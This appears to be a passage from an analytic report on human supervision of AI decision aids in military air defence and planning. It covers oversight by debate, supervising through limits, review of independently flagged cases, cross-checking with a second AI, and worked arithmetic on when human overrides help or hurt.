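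Judges also tend to favour what they already believe, which *Confirmation bias* treats as a challenge for scalable oversight. An officer who expects an attack might find the argument for "missile" more convincing, whichever system made it. Debates also take time to read, so they suit planning staff better than a crew with a minute to decide.

### Alternatives to judging every decision

A commander could supervise the limits on the machine's actions instead of each action. For Patriot, that means deciding where, when and against what kind of target the battery may fire automatically, which people can do before an attack.

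The US Army's cyber headquarters is developing a process in which a board decides, task by task, whether an AI agent should be allowed to work unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). For now, people oversee all of the agents' work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken a support officer six months, so checking every step would use up much of the time saved.

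Setting limits still requires expertise. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, commanders were already supervising through the firing mode and the state of the launchers, and the tactical director lost track of how the two worked together. A mistake about the mode can cause more wrong shots than a mistake about one track, because it can affect every track until someone notices. Supervising through limits therefore requires few modes, displays that make the current mode obvious, and controls such as Weapon Safe that prevent dangerous combinations. It works badly when the limits conflict, as when friendly aircraft return during a missile attack.

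People could also review only the cases that independent evidence calls into question. Suppose the aid makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a different sensor flags 100 cases that include 24 of those mistakes. Suppose also that a supervisor catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct advice.

| | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor reviews all 1,000 cases | 18 | 48.5 | 30.5 worse |
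| Supervisor reviews the 100 flagged cases | 14.4 | 3.8 | 10.6 better |

When reviewing only the flagged cases, the same supervisor improves the result instead of harming it, because the aid is right in only 76% of them. The supervisor also has ten times as long for each case. But six mistakes now go unreviewed, and correct advice in a flagged case may look more suspicious than usual. The supervisor could wrongly override up to 19% of the correct advice in flagged cases before the benefit disappeared.

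Warnings that an aid may be wrong have to come from something other than its own confidence estimate, because an aid that is confidently wrong won't flag its mistake. A second radar or a list of expected flights might reveal the error. Planners could use simple automatic checks of fuel, range and weather. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly proposes that research teams decide in advance when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically and when a person must review it.

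A second AI system could flag possible errors by disagreeing with the first. If each system is right 97% of the time and they err independently, they disagree in about 58 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong in about one. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so a supervisor who chooses correctly more than half the time improves accuracy. But if the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 15 cases without alerting the supervisor.

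*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the same concern in a mathematical model, where the team's result depends on how much the parties' errors overlap and how well each party knows when it is right. Buying from a different company doesn't guarantee different errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their automated review with a model from another family, but warn that the two models could still make similar mistakes. Two targeting systems that use the same images would share any error in those images, so using a different sensor may reduce shared errors more than using a different model.

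Some officers would leave the technical work to software. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who worked on the DASH series, said that AI was freeing people for "high-level decisions that require moral judgement." *The Machine Staff* proposes cutting the part of a headquarters that produces information while largely keeping the part that coordinates it and answers for decisions. It warns that removing too much expertise would make the headquarters less able to cope with combat.

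This division of labour is sensible, but moral and legal judgements depend on facts. An officer can decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable, yet may have only the software's estimate of how many civilians are in a building. If that number is wrong, careful moral reasoning can still lead to the wrong order. The officer therefore needs at least one way to check the facts that matter most. Otherwise the officer is responsible for a decision the software has in effect already made. Hawley says that developers have treated "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to satisfy requirements for human control.

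It may be better to remove the person from some decisions, as Auto GCAS does when a crash is imminent. The case for this is strongest when the task is narrow, there is no time to check, and tests have shown that people make the results worse. It is much weaker for choosing targets from intelligence reports, where there is often time to check and mistakes may never be discovered.

Before a battery fires without supervision, its testers have to show that the machine alone is safe enough in the conditions it will face, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it. A 97% score in an experiment with prepared data falls far short of showing this. Someone also has to keep auditing the machine's decisions, since there will be no human overrides to reveal a drop in accuracy.

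### Whether training can keep pace

The officers running the DASH series generally expect people to keep up with the new tools. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, whose squadron hosts the experiments, said the tools magnify "the skills and training of warfighters." Colonel John Ohlund wants future rounds to present ambiguous problems in which staff must weigh trade-offs, which could help them develop adaptive expertise. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents.

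It is easier to make operators comfortable with an aid than to make them competent at judging its output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH, said that seeing useful but imperfect plans increased her trust in the software. Her increased trust may have been justified, but the experiment's published results don't show whether she and her colleagues could pick out the plans that wouldn't work.

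Hawley considers reliable supervision an unreasonable demand. He borrows Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for machines that still need people to step in but leave them poorly placed to do so. He doesn't oppose such machines, but he sets three conditions for using them prudently. Crews must accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. They also need expertise built on difficult cases. Developers must be able to redesign the system after watching people use it, rather than discovering the problems just before it enters service.

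The override condition supports part of his pessimism. A crew that catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 15% of right advice breaks even with an 80% accurate aid. Under the signal detection model described earlier, if the same crew got no better at telling right advice from wrong, it could break even with a 97% accurate aid only by intervening so rarely that it caught about 4% of errors. Even with the best possible level of caution, it would improve the result in only about 2 cases in 10,000.

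Training can do more if it teaches supervisors to use evidence the aid lacks. An operator may hear a radio call confirming that a particular track is a friendly jet, and a planner may know that a bridge closed this morning or that an ally won't allow flights over its territory. The optimists are most likely to be right about this kind of supervision, but their case weakens as developers feed the same information into the software, because the supervisor then has less to add.

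Measuring crews' actual override rates with planted-error tests would help settle the disagreement, but more accurate aids require longer tests. Suppose evaluators already know that a crew catches 60% of an aid's errors. To be 95% confident that the crew improves on a 97% accurate aid, they would have to see it handle 160 correct recommendations without overriding any. For a 99% accurate aid, they would need 493.
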